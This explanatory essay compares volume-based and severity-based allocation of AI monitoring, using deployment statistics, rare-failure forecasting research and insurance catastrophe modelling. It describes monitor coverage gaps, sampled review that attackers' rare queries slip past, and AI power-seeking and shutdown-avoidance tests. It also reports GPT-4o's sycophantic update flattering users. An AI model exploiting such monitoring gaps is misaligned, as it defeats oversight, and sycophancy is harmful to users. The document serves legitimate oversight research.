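# Should AI oversight follow usage volume or the severity of rare disasters?

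## What do the two rules say, and what is there to divide?

Oversight of deployed AI means watching AI systems while people use them, to notice and act on misuse, malfunction or harm. Developers test their models before release, but tests cannot reproduce everything users will ask for, and a model can respond differently to the same request on different days. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Most people who do it work for the companies that build or run the models, and some work for outside evaluators.

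Overseers cannot examine every use of AI closely, so they have to choose where to focus. They can follow usage, so that a kind of use with 90% of the traffic gets 90% of the attention. Or they can follow severity and concentrate on the few uses that could end in disaster, however rare those uses are. NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and Rao and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether monitoring should be based on risk at all.

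### What oversight consists of

Most of the monitoring is done by automated classifiers, which are models that each check text for one type of violation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses versions of Claude as its classifiers, and several can run alongside a single conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), they process trillions of tokens (word fragments), and the company has to limit both computing overhead and enforcement against harmless content. OpenAI says the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models scan "certain conversations" in real time, with further automated checks for patterns that appear only over time.

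False alarms count against an oversight rule, as its use of computing power does, because each one falls on a user who did nothing wrong or a reviewer who has to clear it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. Roughly a tenth of appeals succeeded, reversing less than 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because most banned users never appealed, for reasons nobody recorded, and the total includes bans that have little to do with dangerous use, such as those for breaking the rules on which countries the company serves. Even if only one ban in a thousand were mistaken, 11,400 accounts would have been wrongly banned in those six months.

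Human review is far slower. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog rud.is reviews the company's report, the pipeline that monitors Anthropic's internal traffic filters its alarms a second time, then passes about 50 cases a week, or some 2,600 a year, to researchers who read them by hand. Money alone does not raise that number quickly. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it was hard to hire qualified experts and train existing staff.

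An investigation begins when an organised actor seems to be behind a flagged item. Anthropic describes six steps in its threat investigators' work: detect suspicious activity, reconstruct what the actor did, identify the actor if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and share them with governments and others. Investigators may follow hacker forums and match internal records against outside data, which takes skill and is hard to speed up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm.

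Audits bring in outsiders, and they are limited by access as much as by labour. For its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent evaluator METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written-out reasoning, and to non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only one part of one company's risk report, but it also drew on a supplementary document that Anthropic had not published.

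A provider's oversight resources are computing power, staff time and tolerated false alarms. These are hard to convert into one another. A cruder classifier uses less computing power but takes more of reviewers' time, because they have to sort through the extra false alarms. Adding computing power also does not produce a trained investigator.

### Coverage and depth

Coverage is the share of activity that a provider monitors at all. Depth is how much effort it puts into each item it monitors. A provider can set the two separately. With 1,000 hours of reviewers' time, it can give 12,000 conversations five minutes each or 1,000 conversations one hour each.

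Anthropic's internal monitoring combines both approaches, according to rud.is. One monitor sees only the model's responses, not the prompts, and runs on every extended-reasoning response from the common agent frameworks (an agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task using software tools). Another monitor sees both prompt and response, and runs on 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which a model uses tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. The monitor with the fullest coverage therefore does the shallower check. These rates also change over time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

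Oversight gives no protection on traffic it doesn't cover, however deep it is elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 outside contractors who gave feedback on the models. The same setting switched off the logging of flags, according to rud.is, so nothing from that traffic reached review. Anthropic later searched the retained transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

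Full coverage can also fail if the check is too shallow. Some campaigns, such as automated influence operations, consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. To catch these, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries account by account. A provider that scanned every message, but only individually, could report 100% coverage and miss the whole campaign. So even if we know that some kind of use receives a tenth of a provider's oversight, we still need to know how the provider has spread that tenth.

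### Frequency, severity and exposure

Frequency is how often something happens in a given period. The frequency of use and the frequency of failure are different quantities, and a heavily used system may fail less often than one that hardly anybody uses. Severity is the size of the loss when a failure occurs. Exposure is the people, money or machinery that a given event could harm. An agent that wrongly deletes a database makes the same mistake on a student's laptop as in a hospital's records office, but the exposure differs, so the severity does too.

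Expected loss combines these. It is the probability of each possible event times the size of the loss, summed over all the events, usually for one year. If every use of a system carries the same small chance of one type of harm, the sum reduces to

expected yearly loss = number of runs × chance of harm per run × size of the loss.

The stake per run is the expected loss from a single use, regardless of the number of runs. It is measured in dollars below, which simplifies the arithmetic but is contestable wherever the harm is to life or health.

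### The two rules

The volume rule divides oversight in proportion to how often each kind of use occurs, so every run gets the same amount of oversight, whatever it is for. One argument for the rule is that a provider can count usage in its own logs but has to guess at the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Monitoring in proportion to use also gives the provider a representative sample of what the system does, which can reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for. A provider that watches only the uses it already fears will mostly learn about those. Another argument is fairness, because ordinary failures hurt identifiable people this year, and most of those people are ordinary users.

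Participants in the NIST workshops gave a reason to distrust usage logs as a guide: the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful. Popular uses generate plenty of logs, so someone who relies on logs to decide where to look may learn a lot about failures that matter little.

The tail rule divides oversight among kinds of use in proportion to how much each contributes to rare, very large losses. It is named after the tail of a probability distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. Small harms do not count under this rule, however many there are. Its defenders can argue that most small harms can be repaired, and that a provider sees enough of them to learn from its mistakes as it goes along. A loss that ruins companies or kills large numbers of people allows neither repair nor this kind of gradual learning.

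Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training models to do well on average, as developers typically do, can fail to control the probability of rare, catastrophic behaviour. A clean record over a billion ordinary exchanges is therefore weak evidence about the exchange that would do the damage. The researchers imagine an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. They suppose that a detector for such proposals exists but would cost too much to run on all the assistant's output. They want to estimate how likely a catastrophic proposal is, but anyone operating the assistant would also have to decide which outputs to check.

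The same work shows a weakness in the tail rule, which depends on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate. If catastrophic behaviour is rare enough, billions of samples may not contain one instance, so the provider cannot measure its probability just by counting. The center hoped to estimate that probability from a model's internal structure instead, but reported that its methods had not yet outperformed an established sampling technique.

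### Three kinds of use

An invented example, with illustrative figures, shows how much the two rules can differ. A provider has three kinds of use in a year: everyday chat with the public, agents that do work for companies, and a specialist service for scientific research.

| Kind of use | Runs a year | Chance of harm per run | Loss if it happens | Stake per run | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
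| Everyday chat | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $0.001 | $1 million |
| Company agents | 10 million | 1 in 500 million | $500 million | $1 | $10 million |
| Specialist research | 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | $10 billion | $100 | $10 million |

For chat, a billion exchanges a year with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm make 10,000 harms, which cost $1 million at $100 each. The stake on each exchange is $100 divided by 100,000, or a tenth of a cent. For the agents, 10 million runs a year at 1 in 500 million make 0.02 events a year, or about one every fifty years. At $500 million per event, the expected cost is $10 million a year, and the stake on each run is $1. For research, 100,000 runs a year at 1 in 100 million make 0.001 events a year, or about one every thousand years. At $10 billion per event, the expected cost is again $10 million a year, but the stake on each run is $100.

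Chat is 99% of the volume. Of the total expected loss of $21 million it is about 5%.

Suppose the provider has 1,000 hours of review. Under the volume rule, chat gets 990 of them, the agents get just under 10, and research gets six minutes. Under the tail rule, chat gets nothing, because its 10,000 separate $100 harms never add up to a disaster. The split between agents and research then depends on the cutoff the provider chooses for a very large loss. If the cutoff is $1 billion, research gets all 1,000 hours. If it is $100 million, both kinds of event qualify, and they get 500 hours each if the provider measures each contribution by its expected loss.

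Dividing oversight by expected loss is a third possible rule, between the other two. It gives chat about 48 of the 1,000 hours and the agents and research about 476 each. The effort on each run is then proportional to its stake, so an agent run gets 1,000 times as much attention as a chat exchange, and a research run gets 100,000 times as much. Small harms still count, but they don't take up most of the hours just because there are many of them.

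Anthropic has come close to adopting this measure. Its August 2026 document, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines the risk from misaligned models as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains unmitigated. This is the product of the probability that a problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. Because the total includes only catastrophic harm, it is an expected loss that leaves out small losses, which moves it some way towards the tail rule. thezvi grants that the definition is true as accounting but doubts that it is much use, because nobody knows how to add up the expected harm of individual computations. The invented example avoids this problem only because its probabilities are stipulated.

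Expected loss also hides differences in how losses are spread over time. The agents and the research service both have an expected loss of $10 million a year, though neither would ever lose that amount in a single year. The agents cause no losses in about 98 years out of 100 and $500 million in each of the others, because a single shared flaw affects many companies at once (insurers call such losses correlated). The research service causes no losses for centuries and then a loss of $10 billion. An exceedance curve shows this difference by giving the yearly probability of losing more than any chosen amount.

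The three rules also leave out how much good an extra hour of oversight would do. The stake per run sets only an upper limit on what is worth spending to check it. A check on one chat exchange loses money if it costs more than a tenth of a cent, even if it never misses a harm, while on a research run the provider could spend up to $100. The table doesn't show whether a reviewer with $100 worth of time could recognise the one dangerous run in 100 million.

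## When does heavy use make a rare failure likely?

The best argument for the volume rule is that if every run of a system carries some small chance of failure, enough runs will produce a failure. A provider should therefore expect to see one first in the system that people use most.

Call the chance that a single run fails p, and the number of runs n. One run goes well with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so

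chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at one in a million and n at one million, the expected number of failures is n × p = 1. The chance of at least one failure is only 63%, because 37% of batches of a million runs contain no failures, while some contain two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures for a model that answers a million queries a day, but approximates the chance as n × p and gets 1. This approximation is accurate only when n × p is well below one.

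| Runs, at a one-in-a-million chance each | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Safety tests sit near the top of this table. They typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, while deployed models handle billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries would miss a one-in-a-million failure 999 times out of 1,000, and a billion queries would produce about 1,000 such failures. After 1,000 runs with no failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 3 million failures in a billion runs.

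In the invented example, chat has 10,000 expected harms a year, so at least one is almost certain. The chance of at least one event in a year is about 2% for the company agents and 0.1% for the research service. If companies ran the agents 100 times as often, with the same chance of harm per run, the expected number of events would rise from 0.02 to 2 a year, and the chance of at least one would rise from 2% to 86%. If a provider never changed its oversight of agents, that oversight would become less adequate as traffic grew.

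The chance of at least one failure depends on whether the runs are independent, although the expected number of failures does not. If failures always came in batches of ten, an expected total of one failure would mean about a one-in-ten chance of having any.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

The formula requires a value for p, which varies from query to query. Most queries almost never lead a model to give a bad answer, but a few often do. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used that variation to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

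A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a particular behaviour. This is more precise than a pass or a fail, because two queries that both got refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

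They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query draws the behaviour when each gets a single answer, and it is the formula above with a separate p for each query:

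aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low, and Jones and colleagues found cases of this in their data. Ten thousand queries that each fail one time in 10,000 give a 63% chance of at least one failure. The volume rule is most persuasive here, because the risk comes from the number of queries and no single query stands out for a provider to watch.

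To make a forecast, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability of every query in a small test. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, they expect that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to shares too small for the test to contain, such as the top one in 100,000, which represents the worst query in a deployment of 100,000.

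As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to −2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 (a chance of about 1 in 460) and −1.78 for the worst in 100,000 (about 1 in 60). So even when the model almost always refuses the worst query in a test, the test results can be used to predict that a deployment 100 times larger will include a query on which the model fails about once in 60 tries.

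For their main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 queries seeking dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small test sets and separate, large "deployment" sets, then made forecasts from the small sets and checked them against the large ones. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

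Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 put the worst-query risk within a factor of ten of its true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all combinations of test and deployment size. The method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error because underestimates give a developer false confidence.

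However, the forecasts can be far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, and a provider would not know beforehand which kind it had. A line fitted through ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test. Forecasts of aggregate risk did somewhat better. When extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to deployments of up to 500,000, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the baseline.

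Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

The researchers also studied use where nobody was attacking the model. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked each assistant multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power or avoid being shut down. The forecast of the worst case was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent would do with real tools.

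Another experiment used the forecasts to choose how to spend a budget for finding the worst query, either on many queries from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. It was right 79% of the time when the two results differed more than a hundredfold. Jones and colleagues suggest that an overseer could also apply the method to live traffic to estimate how much longer a deployment can run at low risk.

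### Repeating the same question

Heavy use also means that many people ask much the same thing. Angell and colleagues repeatedly gave five small open models the same 313 harmful queries from a standard benchmark, with no special attempt to get around the models' safeguards. For each query, they recorded one answer in which the model chose the most likely word at every step, then 10,000 answers with ordinary randomness.

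Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when each was tried once. Within 10,000 tries per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. For the other four models, the rates ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% with one try and from 17.9% to 99.5% within 10,000. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on one try but was ten percentage points lower within 10,000, so a test with one answer per query could not have distinguished them.

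The 74% is the share of queries that produced at least one answer judged harmful in 10,000 attempts, so most answers could still have been harmless. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of producing at least one in that many attempts. Mistakes by the judge, a language model that decided which answers were harmful, could also have inflated the figure. If it had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would have flagged about 63% of the queries without any real failure. Its error rate was probably lower, since it flagged nothing in 82% of the queries for one model, Olmo-3-7B, after checking 10,000 answers to each. But Angell and colleagues list the judge's fallibility among the limits of their method.

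Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute and still gives little information about failures rarer than one in 10,000. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events. They altered a copy of the model so that it misbehaved more often, then sampled answers from the copy. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

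Suppose, again with invented figures, that the original gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered copy one time in 10. In 500 answers from the original, a tester would usually see no harmful ones and estimate the risk at zero. In 500 answers from the copy, the tester would see about 50. If each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the tester counts it as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is then 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000, which matches the original's actual rate.

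In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the copy misbehaves in different ways from the original. The researchers chose their altered copies to limit this problem, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which a provider has but most outside evaluators do not.

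These were small models answering single questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The method is more likely than the percentages to carry over to those models, and it weakens one excuse for ignoring rare failures, that measuring them is impractical.

### Frequent harms that add up

The formula gives the chance of a first failure. For harms that already happen every week, the expected total is more useful. Heavy use can make that total serious even when only a tiny share of users is affected.

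The clearest published figures concern suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These October 2025 estimates appear to be the latest. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update these percentages. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a company executive who put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion by November. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent stayed at 0.15%, it amounted to about 1.35 million people a week in February and 1.8 million in November, an increase of 450,000 from growth in use alone.

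The 1.8 million are people in distress, and most of them may have got a good answer or come to no harm from a bad one. OpenAI said that an updated model had cut responses that fell short of its standards on self-harm by an estimated 65% in real traffic, but it did not give the rate itself. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%, but the company warned that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. So nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many people get a bad response from ChatGPT. But if even 1% of the 1.8 million got a harmful one, that would be 18,000 people in a week.

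Some of these harms are severe. The February update reported that a California court had combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged. In the invented example, each chat failure costs $100. If the billion exchanges also led to one additional death a year, and that death were valued at $10 million, chat's expected loss would rise from $1 million to $11 million, above that of either the agents or the research service.

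Evidence also suggests that existing safeguards miss much of this. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no alert reached the parent. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its process for linking accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages among the millions they have to search.

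Closer monitoring would produce more false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in a million. A classifier that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise 475 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones per million messages, so about 95% of its alarms would be wrong. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing the problem to screening for rare diseases.

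In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o caused a different kind of frequent harm by making the model sycophantic. It flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put weekly users at 500 million at the time. Because the update changed how the model ordinarily behaved, the number of people exposed mattered more than the chance of any single bad reply.

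According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A provider that looked only for catastrophes would probably have missed this. Before launch, OpenAI tested for severe harms such as biological weapons, and the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The company found the problem by watching ordinary use after release, as a provider following the volume rule would do.

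But more of the same data would not have prevented the launch. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and a larger trial would presumably have found more people who liked it. An extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped cause the problem. The useful warning before launch came from a few expert testers who said the model felt slightly off, but the company overrode them because users had responded positively. The company needed to examine a modest number of conversations more closely.

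### Where the argument stops working

The volume rule gives the same answer as allocating oversight in proportion to expected loss when every run has the same expected loss. The chance of failure and the harm it would cause can each vary between runs, as long as their product stays the same. This may be roughly true within one kind of use, such as everyday questions about recipes and homework. In that case, twice as many runs means twice the expected loss, so it makes sense to double oversight too.

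Usage volume can be a very misleading guide to risk when comparing different kinds of use. The formula for the probability of at least one failure counts a $100 mistake and a $10 billion disaster as one failure each, so it ranks chat first and research last, though research has ten times the expected loss. Where losses are heavy-tailed, even the average cost of a failure is hard to know. The elicitation probabilities in both papers also measure only how likely a behaviour is, so someone still has to estimate how much damage it would do.

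Risk can also vary widely within a single kind of use. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, a random sample of 10,000 contains about five such messages. For this reason, OpenAI supplements its measurements of ordinary traffic with tests that focus on the hardest conversations. The mental-health figures therefore support heavy oversight of chat, but not spreading it evenly over every exchange. How many hours of review each kind of conversation should get also depends on what a reviewer can catch.

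The other weakness is that a forecast from past use assumes future use will resemble it. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries between test and deployment, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, while going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their queries, 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to defeat the safeguards. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They then used 30% of the reworded queries and accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, though, if they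 split the rewordings at random, as they seem to have done, because almost every query in the second group would then have a close variant in the first.

People also change how they use a system without intending harm. After withdrawing the sycophantic update, OpenAI said that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Sampling in proportion to use detects this kind of change reasonably well, because a new use appears in the sample as it spreads.

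The risk from hostile use is harder to estimate from usage volume. Suppose a chat model fails half the time on one query, never fails on anything else, and receives that query once in a billion ordinary exchanges. In a year with a billion ordinary exchanges, the expected number of failures would be 0.5. An attacker who found the query would need two tries on average. The risk from attackers therefore depends on how hard they search and what a success would let them do, and hardly at all on the number of ordinary exchanges.

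A sample drawn in proportion to use is also unlikely to contain the attacker's queries. In 1,000 hours of review, at five minutes per run, the hypothetical provider could read 12,000 of its roughly one billion runs. If an attacker sent 50 queries in the year, reviewers would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of reading any of them.

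## How do catastrophe models describe rare losses?

Insurers face a similar problem with hurricanes and earthquakes, because the worst ones are too rare to turn up reliably in a sample. Many insurers turned to catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. These computer simulations estimate the losses that disasters could cause across a set of properties, and how likely each size of loss is.

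Averaging past claims is simpler than using a catastrophe model, and it works for car accidents because an insurer sees thousands of them every year. Rare disasters leave too few claims to average. For example, if a region has a $10 billion earthquake once every 200 years on average, the expected loss is $50 million a year. An insurer with 50 years of records has a 78% chance of finding no such earthquake in them, which makes the average zero. If the records contain one, the average is $200 million, which is four times too high, and more earthquakes would raise it further.

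Old claims also reflect property values that have since changed. Verisk (2026), a company that sells catastrophe models, estimates that the value of property in the countries it models grew by about 7% a year from 2021 to 2025 because of new building and higher construction prices. Insurers can adjust old claims for this growth, but they have no claims to adjust for a disaster that is missing from their records. In *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (Howard, 2026), Verisk's research chief, Jay Guin, gives this as a reason to simulate a wide range of events. Verisk profits from that advice, but the earthquake arithmetic supports it.

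### From a storm to a claim

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of possible events. Each event has a strength, a location or path, and a yearly rate, according to RMS, a modelling company. Modellers use historical data and physical limits to generate storms that nobody has recorded. Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) says that the models simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of events, but stresses that they do not forecast which will occur.

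The next part calculates the hazard, the physical force each event would exert at each place. For a hurricane, this includes wind speed and storm surge height. Verisk adds that wind duration also matters, because hours of strain loosen fasteners until a wall or roof fails.

Exposure is whatever stands in the event's path. The insurer supplies a list of the buildings it covers, with their locations, construction and rebuilding costs. If the insurer knows only a building's district, modellers assume how the value is spread across individual points. Verisk warns that models built on regional averages can hide clusters of old roofs or outdated buildings, which may account for much of the loss in a bad year.

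The vulnerability component of a catastrophe model uses damage functions to convert hazard into damage. A damage function estimates the share of a building's value that a given wind speed would typically destroy, with a range of uncertainty. According to Verisk's *About Catastrophe Models*, structural engineers derive these functions from published research, laboratory tests, surveys of damaged buildings and insurers' claims. Many models also divide a region into zones because building codes and practices differ from place to place, according to Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*.

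Finally, the model applies the policy terms. The deductible is the part of a loss the owner pays, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay.

RMS (2008) applies these steps to a single building, as does this invented example. Suppose a hurricane in the catalogue has a rate of 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years, and would bring winds of 130 miles an hour to a house worth $400,000. The damage function gives 25% damage at that speed, or $100,000, so the insurer pays $90,000 after a $10,000 deductible. This storm therefore adds $180 a year to the expected cost of insuring the house. If it did the same damage to 5,000 such houses, the insurer would owe $450 million at once.

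The model repeats the calculation for every event and every policy to produce an event loss table. Losses also affect one another, because builders and materials are scarce after a large disaster and each repair costs more. Verisk calls this demand surge and estimates that it adds about 10% to average insured losses worldwide, but 23% to the cost of a 1-in-100-year US tropical cyclone.

### From a table of events to a curve

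*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, turns a small event table into an exceedance curve. The table gives each category of hurricane a yearly probability and a loss. The article sorts the events from the largest loss down, then calculates the chance that at least one event with a given loss or a larger one will happen in a given year. For the three largest losses, that chance is 1 − (0.997 × 0.994 × 0.989), or 1.99%.

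| Hurricane | Yearly probability | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15 million | 0.30% | 333 years |
| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8 million | 0.90% | 111 years |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5 million | 1.99% | 50 years |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3 million | 4.93% | 20 years |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1 million | 8.73% | 11 years |

Plotting the third column against the fourth gives the curve. The multiplication treats the categories as independent. The article also assumes that at most one hurricane can strike in a year. Under that assumption, the probabilities would be added instead, giving 9.0% in the last row rather than 8.73%.

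Modellers can also simulate many years and count how many produce a loss of at least a given size. Verisk explains that in a catalogue of 10,000 simulated years, the 40th largest loss has an exceedance probability of 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, which makes it the 250-year loss.

Modelers can rank those years by their largest single loss, which gives the occurrence curve, or by their total losses, which gives the aggregate curve. The article simulates ten years with ten losses each, and the two rankings differ. Year 3 has the second-largest single loss but the third-largest total, while year 9 has the third-largest single loss but the second-largest total. Real losses can also accumulate across events. In 2025, no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States, yet insured losses worldwide passed $100 billion because of record wildfires and a long run of severe thunderstorms that cost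 $771 million each on average.

The curve an insurer needs depends on its contracts for reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Some reinsurance pays when a single event causes a large enough loss, so the insurer needs the occurrence curve. Stop-loss reinsurance pays when the year's total losses pass an agreed amount, so the insurer needs the aggregate curve. The two curves are almost the same if two or more events in one year are very unlikely.

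### What insurers read off the curve

Average annual loss is the expected loss over a year, which is 278,000 in the hurricane table. Insurers use it to set premiums, which have to cover at least this much in the long run, but it describes any particular year poorly. AIR Worldwide (2013) gives an example with an average annual loss of $36 million, in which seven years out of ten fall below the average and two have no hurricane losses.

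The return period of a loss is one divided by the probability of exceeding that loss in a given year. Return periods are convenient for describing rare losses but easy to misread. The chance of exceeding the 200-year loss is 0.5% every year, including the year after it happens. The chance of exceeding it at least once in 30 years is about 14%.

Value at risk is the loss at a chosen point on the curve. The documentation for Aggregate, a software package for modelling insurance losses, defines 99% value at risk as the smallest loss with at most a 1% yearly chance of a larger one. The 99.5% value at risk is the 200-year loss. In the hurricane table it is 8 million, because the yearly chance of a larger loss is 0.3%, which is within the 0.5% limit.

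European law uses this measure to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against bad years. Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, which appears in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets the requirement equal to the value at risk of the insurer's own funds (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities) at 99.5% confidence over one year, the 1-in-200-year standard. The requirement covers investment losses, unpaid debts and operational failures as well as claims, so catastrophes are only part of it.

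The tail average is the mean loss in the worst years, such as the worst 0.5%. In the hurricane table, Category 5 storms account for 0.3 percentage points of that 0.5%, and Category 4 storms account for the other 0.2. The tail average is (0.3 × 15 million + 0.2 × 8 million) ÷ 0.5, or 12.2 million, about 50% more than the value at risk. Insurers can use it to divide capital among their lines of business, because the lines' shares of the losses in those years add up exactly to the total. Modelling software routinely reports the tail average. Verisk's *Summary EP table*, for example, shows it beside the average annual loss.

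Verisk estimates the average annual insured loss worldwide at $171 billion, but puts the 100-year loss at $477 billion and the 250-year loss at $606 billion.

| Region | Average annual loss | 100-year loss | 250-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $124 billion | $433 billion | $565 billion |
| Europe | $24 billion | $101 billion | $128 billion |
| Asia | $10 billion | $58 billion | $79 billion |
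| Latin America | $7 billion | $67 billion | $100 billion |
| Oceania | $5 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |

Asia has a higher average loss than Latin America but a lower 100-year loss, so someone dividing a budget between the two would first have to decide which figure matters. The regional averages add up to the world average, apart from rounding, but the regional 100-year losses add up to $694 billion, compared with $477 billion for the world, because terrible years in different regions seldom coincide.

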